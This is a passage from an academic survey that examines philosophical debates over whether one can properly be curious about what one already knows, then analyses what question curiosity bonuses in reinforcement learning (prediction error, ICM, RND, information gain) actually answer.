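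Archer thinks this proves too much. People can naturally say that they are wondering whether the bank is open and that they believe it is, but aren't sure. If wondering always involved neutrality, they would be reporting a conflict in their minds, and they don't seem to be. The objection doesn't affect the norm about knowledge, because these speakers don't claim to know, but it threatens the stricter norm, which forbids wondering about a question while believing an answer to it.

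### Lost keys and stalled recall

Friedman's own examples have become the main evidence against her norm. In one, a colleague told you last month that she would be on leave in Paris this term. Yesterday you didn't remember the conversation and wondered why she had missed a talk, but today you remember it. In the other, you put your keys in your tennis bag and later spend 20 minutes wondering where they are before you remember. You learn nothing new by remembering in either case, so you knew the answer while you were wondering.

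Friedman uses these cases to show that people can be curious about what they already know. She also thinks the cases support the norm, because people who then remember the answer feel that they needn't have wondered and were confused to do so.

Archer denies that Beth, the owner of the keys, does anything wrong by wondering where they are. Wondering is often a good way to jog one's memory, and it may be the only way if there is no note to consult and no witness to ask. Even if forgetting were a fault, trying to repair it would not be another, just as apologising to a friend whose feelings one has hurt is not a second wrong.

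Friedman could reply that Beth's wondering is bad only in some respect. Archer asks which respect, since her wondering isn't irrational, immoral or imprudent. A norm that people can break without doing anything objectionable is closer to "a friendly suggestion".

Perhaps the norm should forbid curiosity only when a person is *aware* of knowing the answer. Friedman rejects this. She argues that if there is nothing wrong with being curious about what one knows, it is hard to see how becoming aware of it could make it wrong. This is a good argument if awareness changes nothing else. But when Beth remembers where her keys are, she gets the answer back as well as noticing that she knows it, so wondering can no longer help her find it.

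The keys are also a slightly awkward example of curiosity. Smith notes that Beth wants the answer so that she can get her keys, whereas curiosity is usually a desire for knowledge at least partly for its own sake. The absent colleague is a better example in this respect.

### Whether a blameless breach is still a breach

Sapir and van Elswyk defend the norm by distinguishing two senses in which an act can be improper. It is improper in the primary sense if it breaches the norm, and in the secondary sense if the person is justified in believing that it does. In their example of straightforward impropriety, Nikolai knows that he has leftover milk, but wonders whether he has any and opens the fridge to check. Beth also breaches the norm, but she has good reason to believe that she doesn't know where her keys are. Sapir and van Elswyk call her inquiry well-intentioned and say that such breaches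 are usually excusable. She is like the driver in the previous section who misread a speed limit because of an optical illusion.

This is a fair answer to the simplest version of the case, but Archer also has a harder one. Suppose Beth is sure she will remember the location if she waits. She would rather not wait, so she asks an observant friend who was with her the whole time. Her decision seems perfectly reasonable. Yet she can't excuse her question by saying she thought she didn't know, because she expects to remember without help. If she knows that she knows, her question is improper in both senses.

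### Whether belief is enough to rule out curiosity

Sapir and van Elswyk also argue that only knowledge rules out inquiry, so they reject Don't Believe and Inquire. Friedman supports that norm with three versions of a murder case, in which a doctor has been shot in Oxford and Inspector Morse is on the case. In the first, Morse doesn't know who did it and is curious. In the second, he shot the doctor himself and only pretends to investigate. In the third, he also pretends to investigate, but he is innocent. An old enemy has convinced him that he is the killer by implanting false memories in his mind and planting evidence in his flat. Friedman finds it as hard to think of Morse as curious about who killed the doctor in the third version as in the second. Since Morse doesn't know who the killer is in the third version, she concludes that belief conflicts with curiosity even without knowledge.

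Sapir and van Elswyk reply that the deceived Morse both believes an answer and is justified in believing that he *knows* it, so any curiosity would be improper in the secondary sense under the original norm. To test whether belief alone makes curiosity improper, we need someone who believes an answer without thinking that he knows it.

They point to everyday hedging, where a speaker who says "I believe so" can believe the answer and still properly look for it. Friedman concedes that "I believe Alice left for the day, but let me check" doesn't sound too bad. But she points out that the second half reports an action, not a state of curiosity, and that some philosophers deny that such hedges report beliefs at all. "I think it's raining out but I wonder whether it's raining out" sounds quite bad to her. Archer, though, hears nothing wrong with saying that one is wondering whether the bank is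 open but believes it is.

When careful speakers disagree about sentences this similar, we can't use the sentences to decide the matter. Sapir and van Elswyk's other argument is stronger. If the goal of inquiry is to know a complete answer, that explains why inquiry should end with knowledge, but not why it should end with a belief that falls short of knowledge. The argument depends on knowledge being the goal, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that conviction is enough to satisfy curiosity.

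### The tip of the tongue

Smith argues that curiosity about knowledge stored in memory often does not violate the norm at all. Smith bases this on the experience of feeling that one knows an answer but being unable to recall it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, or a tip-of-the-tongue state when the answer seems about to come to mind.

These feelings are fairly reliable. Smith describes studies from the 1960s in which J. T. Hart asked people questions they couldn't answer and later gave them a multiple-choice test. People who felt strongly that they knew an answer were three times more likely to pick it out, while those who felt they didn't know it did no better than chance. The feeling seems to come from clues, not from a glimpse of the answer. Someone who can't say who wrote *The Catcher in the Rye* may recognise the title, or recall the author's nationality or having read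 the book. The feeling can therefore mislead, but so can eyesight, and we still know things by looking. Smith concludes that people with stalled recall often know that they know the answer, as Archer's second Beth does. The excuse of justified ignorance doesn't apply to them.

Smith uses a 2005 experiment by Jordan Litman and colleagues to connect these feelings with curiosity. They gave participants 12 general-knowledge questions about history, literature and science, each with a one-word answer, such as the name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany (Luther). For each question, participants reported whether they knew the answer, didn't know it or had it on the tip of their tongue. If they said they knew it, they wrote it down. Otherwise, they rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that they could recognise it in a multiple-choice test. In every case, they then rated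 how curious they were to see the answer, on a four-point scale from "not at all curious" to "very curious".

Litman and colleagues then gave each participant 12 sealed envelopes, each with one of the questions on the front and its answer inside. Participants could open as many as they liked, or none, but were supposed to open only those whose answers they wanted to see. They reported the most curiosity about answers on the tip of their tongue, and they opened the envelopes containing those answers most often.

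Opening an envelope is a good measure of curiosity because it takes some effort and the only reward is the answer. But the experiment doesn't show that the people who opened envelopes knew the answers. Some tip-of-the-tongue states are false alarms, and nearly knowing a name may not count as knowing it. Participants were also choosing to read an answer, not to search their memories for it. The result shows that curiosity is strong when an answer feels close, but not that curiosity helps people retrieve the answer.

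Smith fills part of this gap with other research. The stronger the feeling of knowing, the more likely people are to begin searching their memories, and the feeling also predicts how long they search. Maciej Hanczakowski and colleagues had participants study 60 pairs of words and then tested them by showing one word from each pair. When participants couldn't supply the missing word, they asked to study the pair again more often if they felt that they knew the word, and they learned those pairs more effectively. Smith hypothesizes that the feeling arouses curiosity, which drives the search, but admits that the causal relationship is difficult to establish.

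If the hypothesis is right, curiosity about stored knowledge is useful, and Smith infers that it is appropriate. The comparison with hunger now counts against the norm, because hunger is appropriate when it leads people to food they need, and this curiosity leads people to knowledge they can't otherwise use.

Beth's attitudes don't seem to conflict, since she can consistently say that she knows where her keys are but can't think of it. Usefulness alone wouldn't rule out a conflict, because two contradictory beliefs might also be useful. Her attitudes would conflict if curiosity required neutrality about the answer, but Archer's bank example already gives reason to doubt that it does.

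Friedman offers another response, suggesting that people first judge, perhaps without noticing, whether an answer is likely to be in memory, and look for it there if so. They become genuinely curious only when they judge that it isn't likely to be there. On this view, someone searching for a name on the tip of her tongue isn't yet curious. Smith replies that this conflicts with the experiments, in which people were most curious about answers they felt they had in memory.

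One could also defend the norm by denying that blocked information counts as knowledge. Smith objects that this draws an arbitrary line. Most of what anyone knows is out of mind at any given moment, and some of it takes longer to recall. If the answer comes back without new evidence, the delay doesn't seem to show that the person had stopped knowing it.

### A norm about knowledge before the mind

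Smith suggests that Ben's case seems odd because the answer is before his mind, not simply because he knows it. To test this, Smith changes the keys example. Francine puts her keys in her tennis bag. When she is ready to leave, she feels that she knows where they are but can't recall the place. She is intensely curious for ten minutes before she remembers. Smith sees nothing wrong with her curiosity, although her memory could be better.

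This leads to a replacement, the Non-occurrent Knowledge Norm, under which one ought not to be curious about a question while *occurrently* knowing a complete answer to it. Occurrent knowledge is knowledge one currently has in mind. The child would breach this norm if she were curious about the card's colour while looking at the red card or thinking of what she saw. If she can't bring the colour to mind the next day, she can be curious about it and open the box again without breaching the norm.

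Smith also suggests two aims that curiosity might have if this is right. It might aim at occurrent knowledge, the kind that people can use in planning and acting, or at knowledge in general, some of which is already in the person's own memory. The second suggestion keeps the familiar aim, but that aim then no longer supports a general norm against being curious about what one knows.

Smith finds the new norm plausible but has doubts about it, because a person may have an answer in mind without recognising that it answers her question. Friedman raises the same difficulty with Superman, who is secretly Clark Kent. Lois believes that Superman came to the party and wonders whether Clark came. If both names refer to the same man, and so "Superman came" and "Clark came" express the same proposition, then she already believes the answer to her question. Friedman sets such cases aside by suggesting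 that her norm may cover only people who realise, or should realise, that what they believe answers their question.

The other, more basic doubt is whether anyone can be curious about something they occurrently know. If nobody can, the new norm forbids something that never happens.

### Double-checking and intentions

People also check things they haven't forgotten. In a much-discussed example, a surgeon called Evelyn has studied a patient's file and knows that she is to remove the left kidney. Before operating, she looks at the chart again "to be absolutely sure". Unlike Whitcomb with his alarm clock, she seems to be doing what she should.

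Jane Friedman allows double-checking but holds that a fully rational person gives up the belief before reopening the question. It seems strange to require this of Evelyn, who would have to stop believing that the left kidney is the one to remove when she only wants to be more secure in that belief. The norm's defenders could instead say that she is inquiring into a new question, such as whether she can be certain. Elise Woodard objects that this risks crediting people with complicated questions that they aren't asking.

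In *Intentions and Inquiry*, Daniel Friedman keeps the question the same but changes what would settle it. On this account, inquirers intend to answer a question by forming a particular attitude towards an answer, which may be belief, knowledge, certainty or something else that commits them to the answer's truth. The ignorance norm then becomes a requirement of rationality that someone who intends to settle a question by forming a particular attitude must not already have that attitude towards a complete answer.

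The requirement follows from a more general one, that it is irrational to intend to do something you believe you have already done. A president who has just been sworn in can't sensibly intend to become president, although she can intend to become president again. Likewise, someone who believes she knows the answer can't sensibly intend to come to know it. Evelyn can sensibly intend to become certain, because she isn't certain yet. Checking again with the same intention would be irrational, and if Whitcomb wants only to know that his alarm works, his fifth check is clearly irrational for this reason.

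When people wonder about something they know because they can't recall it, the failure of memory is usually excusable. But we may criticise someone who caused the failure by taking a pill that interferes with memory, or by being careless about what she knows. This account has the same weakness as Sapir and van Elswyk's reply, since people with a strong feeling of knowing often realise that they have the answer.

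The account explains double-checking well, but its flexibility makes it hard to test. Whenever a further check seems reasonable, a defender can say that the person intended to reach a stronger attitude. Without independent evidence of what people intend, the norm would fit almost any case. Whitcomb's denial that he was after certainty is evidence of this kind.

The account also applies the norm to intentions rather than to curiosity. Daniel Friedman counts a bored scientist who works on an assigned question as an inquirer, even if she isn't curious about it. Someone who daydreams about the charges of subatomic particles, with no plan to learn anything, is curious but is not a serious inquirer, and has no intention for the norm to govern. Even if the account is right about inquiry, it gives no reason to think that curiosity alone is wrong in someone who knows the answer.

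### Forbidden or impossible?

As Archer notes, it makes no sense to prohibit something impossible. Someone who thinks that knowledge and curiosity can never coexist therefore has no use for an ignorance norm, and can explain the odd sentences more simply by saying that the speaker claims to be in a state that nobody can be in. Friedman cites Jason Stanley, who holds that anyone wondering who was at a party certainly doesn't know who was there.

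It seems possible to be curious about stored knowledge. Otherwise, either Beth doesn't know where her keys are or she isn't wondering where they are, and both are hard to believe. The real dispute is whether such curiosity is ever improper. Smith and Archer have the stronger case, mainly because the appeal to blamelessness fails when people know that they know.

Cases in which someone is aware of already knowing the answer are more difficult. One could say that if Ben really is curious about Craig's earlier roles, he must have lost some confidence, and with it his knowledge. Jane Friedman also finds it hard to imagine Morse being curious about a murder while fully aware that he knows he committed it. But she finds it equally hard to imagine someone being fully aware of believing both a proposition and its denial, and she treats that as incoherent, not impossible. Whitcomb's alarm clock example,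 if he describes it correctly, is an actual case of someone being curious about a question while aware of the answer.

"Impossible" can also mean two things here. Having the answer in mind may stop curiosity only because of how human psychology works. Carruthers's account makes this plausible, since it holds that a signal of ignorance triggers curiosity. A creature with a different psychology might then stay curious. Or curiosity may by its nature be incompatible with having the answer in mind, in which case no creature or machine could be curious in that situation. If curiosity about what one occurrently knows is merely forbidden, something that keeps seeking an answer it has in mind may be curious and violating the norm. If such curiosity is impossible by nature, whatever drives the search is not curiosity about that question, so the norm isn't violated.

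## Prediction-error bonuses and the question a prediction answers

A reinforcement learner could take the child's place in front of the two boxes, with a prediction-error bonus as its only reward. Before a box opens, part of the program predicts what the agent will see. A prediction that the card is red answers, rightly or wrongly, the question of what colour it is, so we should look for the bonus's question in the target variable, which here means the quantity that the program predicts.

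### Guess, look, payment

Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, describes the cycle in a general form. The simplest case has five steps:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as opening the left box, and the predictor, also called the world model, computes what the agent will observe as a result.
2. The agent performs the action and observes the outcome.
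3. The program compares the outcome with the prediction and pays the agent a bonus that grows with the error.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the predictor so that its error would be smaller if the same thing happened again.
5. The agent's own learning algorithm uses the bonus to adjust which actions the agent prefers.

Let red count as 1 and blue as 0, and let the bonus be the squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the card's value. A predictor with no information about the left card starts at 0.5, so the first bonus is 0.25 whichever colour appears. Suppose the card is red and each adjustment moves the prediction halfway towards 1. The first three predictions are then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the bonuses are 0.25, 0.0625 and about 0.016. Later bonuses keep shrinking towards zero.

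The right box holds a new card each time. If the prediction stays at 0.5, the bonus is 0.25 on every look, and no other prediction does better on average. For a prediction *p*, the average squared error is

½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*² = 0.25 + (*p* − 0.5)²

which is never less than 0.25. Moving halfway towards each new card makes matters worse, because the prediction keeps chasing the last card, and the bonus then averages about 0.33. An agent that learns from these bonuses will come to prefer the right box, which is a small case of the noisy-TV problem, the tendency of an agent paid for prediction error to stay with randomness it can never predict.

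Training on squared error drives a predictor towards the average outcome, as Bhaskara and Wang (2026) note in *Curiosity-Critic*. For the right box, a prediction of 0.5 matches the proportion of red cards but doesn't answer the question of what colour a particular card is. The bonus measures the error in predicting that colour, so it stays high.

The program also can't compute the bonus until the card is in view, whereas the child is curious while the box is still closed. In terms of Whitcomb's comparison with hunger, the bonus is more like the pleasure of eating than the hunger. If the bonus were curiosity, every prediction-error bonus would violate the ignorance norm, because the agent is already looking at the answer when it receives the bonus.

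The agent's value estimate, its forecast of how much reward will follow from opening the box, is a better candidate for curiosity. The estimate exists before the agent looks inside, and it influences the agent's choice. But the agent has to learn it from earlier bonuses, so it first opens the left box by chance or because of the starting values the designer set. The estimate also forecasts only an amount of reward and contains no information about colour.

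### Curiosity and boredom in 1991

An early and influential version is the one that Schmidhuber (1991) proposed in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. It has two parts, both neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. The world model predicts the next input from earlier inputs and actions, and the controller chooses the actions. In its simplest form, the bonus is

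bonus = ‖prediction − observation‖²

The prediction and the observation are both lists of numbers, and the double bars mean the distance between them. A later review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019), treats the two networks as opponents because the controller maximises the same error that the world model minimises.

A companion paper, Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), explains the "boredom" in the name. As the world model learns to predict a situation, the bonus for that situation shrinks, and the controller turns to parts of the environment that are still unpredictable. The paper defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". This definition is closer to the desire-to-know view than to the questioning view, since such an agent would want a better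 predictor, not the answer to a particular question.

The bonus doesn't quite match the definition, because it rewards error even when the predictor can't improve, as at the right box, where more experience wouldn't reduce the error. In the companion paper, Schmidhuber identified this flaw and proposed rewarding improvement instead. In a test environment with 100 states and partly random reactions, the predictor's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster with the new bonus than with random search.

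In the original implementation, one output unit also learned to forecast the world model's error before the outcome, and the controller's goal was to activate that unit. While the box was still closed, the system could therefore register that a surprise was likely. But this forecast answers a question about how wrong the world model will be, not about the card.

The world model's prediction does answer a question about the environment. Schmidhuber later gave one, writing that babies and scientists get better at answering questions such as "what happens if I do this or that?" In the 1991 scheme, the model predicts the whole next input, so the corresponding question has a different answer for every possible combination of sensor readings. For an agent with a camera, the question at the left box is what value every pixel will have when the box opens. The card's colour follows from a complete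 answer, but the child's question is much coarser. A change in the lighting would earn the agent a bonus even though it is irrelevant to what the child wants to find out.

A version from 1997 came closer to definite questions. Schmidhuber describes a single agent with two competing policies, which together design experiments with two possible outcomes. The policies may bet on the outcome beforehand. If their predictions differ and both accept the bet, the agent runs the experiment and the loser gives reward to the winner. Each experiment corresponds to a question with two cells, like whether the left card is red, and the agent picks the experiment itself. The reward still comes only after the result.

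### Predicting learned features

Predicting every pixel is difficult, and many pixels don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so its bonus stays high even though the leaves don't affect the agent. The researchers wanted the agent to predict only what it can control and what can affect it.

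Their design, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), first turns each image *s* into a shorter list of numbers, φ(*s*), called its features. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training the features for this purpose encourages them to keep whatever reveals the action. A forward model then receives the current features and the action, and predicts the features of the next image. The bonus is the forward model's error:

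bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − actual φ(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²

Here *s*ₜ₊₁ is the next image and η is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a maze of nine rooms based on the video game *Doom*. The only task reward was for reaching a vest, 270 steps from the start by the best route. The agent with ICM achieved a mean score of 100%, and the same learner without a bonus scored 0%. A version that predicted pixels learned about as quickly, so this result supports prediction-error bonuses in general more than learned features. When the start was 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in 66% of runs and the pixel version never did. This second result favours learned features, but the evidence is weak because each method had only three runs.

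The question "What will I see if I do this?" fits ICM well if "see" covers only what the features record. Two images with the same features count as the same outcome, so they belong to the same cell. The designers don't choose these cells by hand, and the cells change as the features develop, whereas a person who is curious about the colour of a card normally keeps the same question until she has looked.

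In the box example, the bonus can depend heavily on which features ICM learns. The agent can tell which action it took just from seeing the left box open, so training the inverse model doesn't push the features to include the card's colour. If they leave it out, the forward model can learn to predict them perfectly, and the bonus for both boxes falls to zero without the predictor learning the colour of the left card. If the features happen to keep the colour, the bonus will behave much as in the squared-error calculation. So although ICM's prediction answers a question of the right general form, training may remove the card's colour from that question, which is the part a curious child would care about.

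### Predicting the output of a random network

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The predictor may have trained on too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack the necessary information or capacity, or training may have failed to find the best predictor. They wanted a bonus that responds to the first, because it shows that a situation is new to the agent. So they chose a target that contains no randomness and that the predictor can match.

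Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses a target network whose weights are set at random and never change. This network turns each observation *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). The predictor receives the same observation and learns to produce the same list. The bonus is

bonus = ‖predicted *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

The predictor's error tends to be small for observations like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the more examples of a digit the predictor had trained on, the smaller its error was on new images of that digit.

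The best-known result comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards may be hundreds of actions apart. An agent with RND reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The agent scored 400 when the bonus was instead for failing to predict the next observation and the rest of the method was unchanged. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, but the rest of the method also contributed to the higher score. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses in the same agent and found that an older one, based on estimated visit counts, did as well as the newer ones on this game. It used the RND bonus without the other techniques from the 2018 paper.

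It is hard to find a question that the target in random network distillation (RND) answers. The predictor receives the same observation as the target network whose output it has to match, so the agent has already seen that observation before the predictor makes its prediction.

One candidate is "What will the target network produce for this image?" Given the network's weights, the answer can be calculated and is the same in every possible world. The partition then has only one cell, and a proper question needs at least two. We could get many cells by letting the worlds differ in the random weights the program started with, but the question would then be about the program's own parts, not anything in the boxes.

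Another candidate is "How often have I seen something like this?" This question is at least about what has happened, and *HAC Explore* (2021) describes RND as a simple way to measure how often an agent has visited a state. But the predictor doesn't estimate the number of visits, even though its error varies with that number. Learning the number would satisfy a person who wondered how often she had seen a painting, whereas the agent earns its bonus by reaching unfamiliar observations.

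The question "What is in the places I haven't been?" fits the agent's behaviour better, since the bonus draws it into new rooms. Yet the agent could receive the bonus without learning anything that would help it predict what happens in a room. Burda and colleagues mention that even a predictor whose target is always zero can supply a useful exploration bonus. Such a predictor still needs training before it outputs zero for a new type of observation, so its error can indicate novelty. If a bonus can encourage exploration with a target that is the same whatever the room contains, it doesn't need to involve a question about the world.

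With the two boxes, RND does what we might want from a curious agent. If the left card is red, the agent can see only a red card on the left and a red or a blue card on the right. Once the predictor has trained on all three sights, the bonus is close to zero for both boxes. The agent still can't predict the next right-hand card any better than before, but it no longer receives a bonus for looking.

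### Newer bonuses

Researchers still use both designs. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes ICM and RND in a representative set of curiosity methods, alongside a method first published that year, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses RND as a baseline. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) adds an RND bonus to the task reward in a system where several agents learn together.

One recent line of work subtracts the part of the error that learning can't remove. In the method of Bhaskara and Wang, the program recalculates the predictor's error on each observation after the predictor has learned from it. A second network, the critic, learns to forecast this remaining error from the state and the action. The bonus is then

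bonus = current error − critic's estimate of the error that will remain

If the estimate is always zero, this bonus reduces to the 1991 bonus or to ICM, depending on what the predictor predicts. In a grid world with both predictable and random parts, the new bonus produced a more accurate world model in less time than raw prediction error, visit counts or RND did. The grid world is deliberately simple, so the result is weak evidence about more complicated environments. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) mentions this method and another from 2025 as examples of a move towards rewarding improvement instead of raw error.

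An accurate critic changes the result of the squared-error calculation. The error that will remain is 0.25 for the right box and zero for the left. A predictor that starts at 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.25 from the first look at the left card, and nothing from the right box as long as it stays at 0.5. The predictor's target is still the next observation, but the bonus now measures how much the prediction could improve, which is closer to Schmidhuber's 1991 definition of curiosity.

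Other researchers have changed how the bonus combines with the task reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a novelty bonus can change which policy is best, so that the agent seeks novelty at the expense of the task. It describes two recent methods, PBIM and ADOPS, that correct certain bonuses so that the best policy for the task does not change.

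A bonus for surprise can also lead an agent away from a question it could easily settle. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display. Play mode keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent gets a higher reward for observations to which its forecast gave a lower probability.

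Viteri and colleagues prove that, for every discount factor between 0 and 1, the policies that earn the most of this reward are exactly those that skip the inspection, so better training wouldn't correct this preference. The display is like the right box for an agent that already knows the odds. The agent can't learn anything more from the display about how the machine works, but each new observation is still uncertain.

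### Surprise in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct responses. *CDE* (2025) adds a "curiosity" bonus for surprising responses, meaning those to which the model gave low probability. Since this could encourage improbable but poor answers, the method caps the bonus relative to the original reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly rewards reasoning steps whose tokens had a low average probability, with a penalty to stop a few very improbable tokens from dominating.

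These bonuses measure surprise at the model's own output. The corresponding question is "What will I write?", and the model answers it by writing. Whether the response is correct is a different question and doesn't affect the surprise, which the program can compute before anyone checks the text. *CDE* has another signal that comes closer to a question about an outcome. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) explains that this signal measures how much several critics disagree. Critics are networks that estimate future reward in reinforcement learning, so the corresponding question is how much reward will follow.

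Prediction error can also guide a language model while it generates text. In *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026), a separate predictor predicts the model's internal state at a deep layer, and the program converts both the prediction and the actual state into probabilities for the next token. It then favours tokens that are more probable under the actual state than under the prediction. As in RND, the target variable is part of the machinery rather than the world outside it.

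*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same kind of error as a penalty, to steer the choice among a language model's responses away from unfamiliar ones. An exploration bonus instead makes options with large errors more attractive. The error indicates how unfamiliar something is, but the designer decides whether the system seeks or avoids it.

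## Information-gain bonuses and the question they are measured against

An agent that receives a bonus for squared error keeps returning to the right box, because each new card is as hard to predict as the last. An information-gain bonus depends instead on how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Some information-gain bonuses solve the noisy-TV problem, but others would keep the agent at the right box forever. An observation carries different amounts of information about different things, so the result depends on which of them someone chooses to count.

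### Surprise, entropy and expected information gain

If an agent gives an event probability *p* and the event happens, its surprise is −log₂ *p*, in units called bits. An event that was certain has a surprise of 0 bits, one with probability a half has 1 bit, and one with probability a quarter has 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprise of a variable *X*, with each possible value weighted by its probability:

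H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about *X*. An agent that thinks the left card is equally likely to be red or blue has 1 bit of entropy about its colour. If it thought red twice as likely as blue, the entropy would be 0.918 bits. Once it has seen the card, the entropy is zero.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, drew on these ideas to measure how much an experiment can teach. The measure starts from a prior, the probabilities that the experimenter gives to each possible value of an unknown parameter before the experiment. Lindley applied it to experiments meant to produce knowledge of the world, not a decision. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, write it out for any "unknown quantity of interest", *Q*:

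expected information gain about *Q* = H(*Q*) − average H(*Q* after the observation)

The average covers every observation the agent might make, weighted by its probability. Information theorists call this the mutual information between *Q* and the observation. The formula is undefined until someone specifies *Q*. If *Q* is the colour of the left card, for example, the first look has an expected gain of 1 bit and later looks have none.

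### Several questions about one card

Suppose the agent doesn't know how often the mechanism in the right box draws red. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely. How much should it expect to learn from the first card?

If *Q* is the colour of this card, one look gives 1 bit of information, because red and blue are equally likely at this stage and the look removes all the uncertainty.

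If *Q* is the proportion of red (the box's bias), the expected gain is much smaller. Mutual information is symmetric, so the agent can expect to learn as much about the bias from seeing the card as it would learn about the card from knowing the bias. An agent that knew the bias would usually still be unsure of the card, whose entropy would be 1 bit if the box drew red half the time, 0.469 bits if it drew red nine times in ten, and zero if it always drew red. The average over all biases is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.721 bits. Knowing the bias would therefore cut the card's entropy from 1 bit to 0.721 bits on average, so the expected gain about the bias from seeing the card is 0.279 bits.

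If the first card was red, high proportions of red become more probable than low ones, and the agent gives red a probability of two thirds on the next draw. The second card's entropy is then 0.918 bits. The average entropy that would remain if the agent knew the bias is still 0.721 bits, because a box that draws red nine times in ten is as predictable as one that draws red once in ten. The expected information gain about the bias from the second card is the difference, 0.197 bits. The figures are the same if the first card was blue.

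| Look at the right box | Expected bits about "Which colour this time?" | Expected bits about "How biased is the box?" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.279 |
| Second | 0.918 | 0.197 |
| Third, after one red and one blue | 1 | 0.158 |
| 101st, after fifty of each | 1 | 0.007 |

By the third look, the agent is as unsure of the colour as it was at the start, but has less left to learn about the bias. By the 101st, it has almost nothing left to learn about the bias and still can't predict the card.

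The same equation holds on every row:

average surprise at the card = expected information gain about the bias + average surprise that would remain if the agent knew the bias

Researchers call the last term aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness that would remain even if the mechanism were fully known. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses this relation to criticise prediction-error bonuses, which reward the whole left-hand side, including the noise. It proposes rewarding only the information gain.

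But average surprise is an information gain too. If *Q* is the colour of the card in the box now, its entropy is the average surprise before the look and zero afterwards, so the expected gain equals the average surprise. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that the information a variable shares with itself is its entropy. A bonus for surprise and a bonus for learning about the bias are thus both information-gain bonuses, but for different questions. The surprise bonus measures progress on "Which colour this time?", which is a new question after every draw, while the other bonus measures progress on "How biased is the box?", which stays the same.

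This result is about averages that the agent calculates from its own probabilities. If the box really draws red half the time but the agent expects red with probability two thirds, its surprise will average 1.085 bits, not the 0.918 it calculates. Squared error behaves similarly, with variance in place of entropy. The variance of an unseen card is 0.25 when both colours are equally likely, and looking removes all of it. The result doesn't extend to random network distillation, whose predictor has the observation before it makes its prediction.

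An information-gain bonus can therefore have its own noisy-TV problem. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. If the target is the state of the world, including the face the die shows, every throw yields about 2.585 bits, and the agent can keep throwing forever. A throw yields no information if the target is instead the die's bias and the agent already knows the die is fair.

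Writers use "information gain" for more than one target. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that people use it both for the state of the world and for a model's parameters. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, define it as the effect of a stimulus on what an agent expects to come next, and mention that some classifications treat it as a form of surprise. The first card from the right box gives the agent only 0.082 bits of information about the *next* card's colour. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that this figure can't exceed the information the card gives about the bias when the draws are independent given the bias, since the first card then gives information about the next one only through the bias.

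### How a variable matches a question

A target variable, like a question, divides the possible worlds into cells. Information gain depends only on that division and how probable the cells are. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that mutual information doesn't change if someone renames the values of *Q* one for one. If red and blue became 1 and 0, or *rouge* and *bleu*, the first look would still give 1 bit.

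The match also holds when one question includes another. A complete answer to "How biased is the box?" also answers the coarser question "Does the box draw red more often than blue?" The first card gives 0.279 bits about the finer question and 0.189 bits about the coarser one. It could not give more about the coarser one, because any information about whether the box favours red is also information about its exact bias.

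This also works for partial answers. If Ann, Bob and Carla could each have come to the party, and all eight guest lists are equally likely, the question of who came has 3 bits of entropy. Learning that Ann stayed home leaves four lists, or 2 bits. The news therefore provides 1 of the 3 bits needed to answer who came, and the only bit needed to answer whether Ann came.

There are two differences. The first is that a partition has no probabilities, so it registers progress only when an observation rules out a cell. A red card rules out only the possibility that the box never yields a red card, which leaves "How biased is the box?" about as open as before. The information measure still counts 0.279 bits, because the card shifts probability from low proportions of red to high ones. The measure is therefore better at explaining gradual learning, such as the young rat's declining interest in a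 maze as it gets to know it. The second difference is a limitation of the measure. A variable has exactly one value in each world, so no variable matches a mention-some question, such as the tourist's about where to buy an Italian newspaper.

### Rewarding changes in a model

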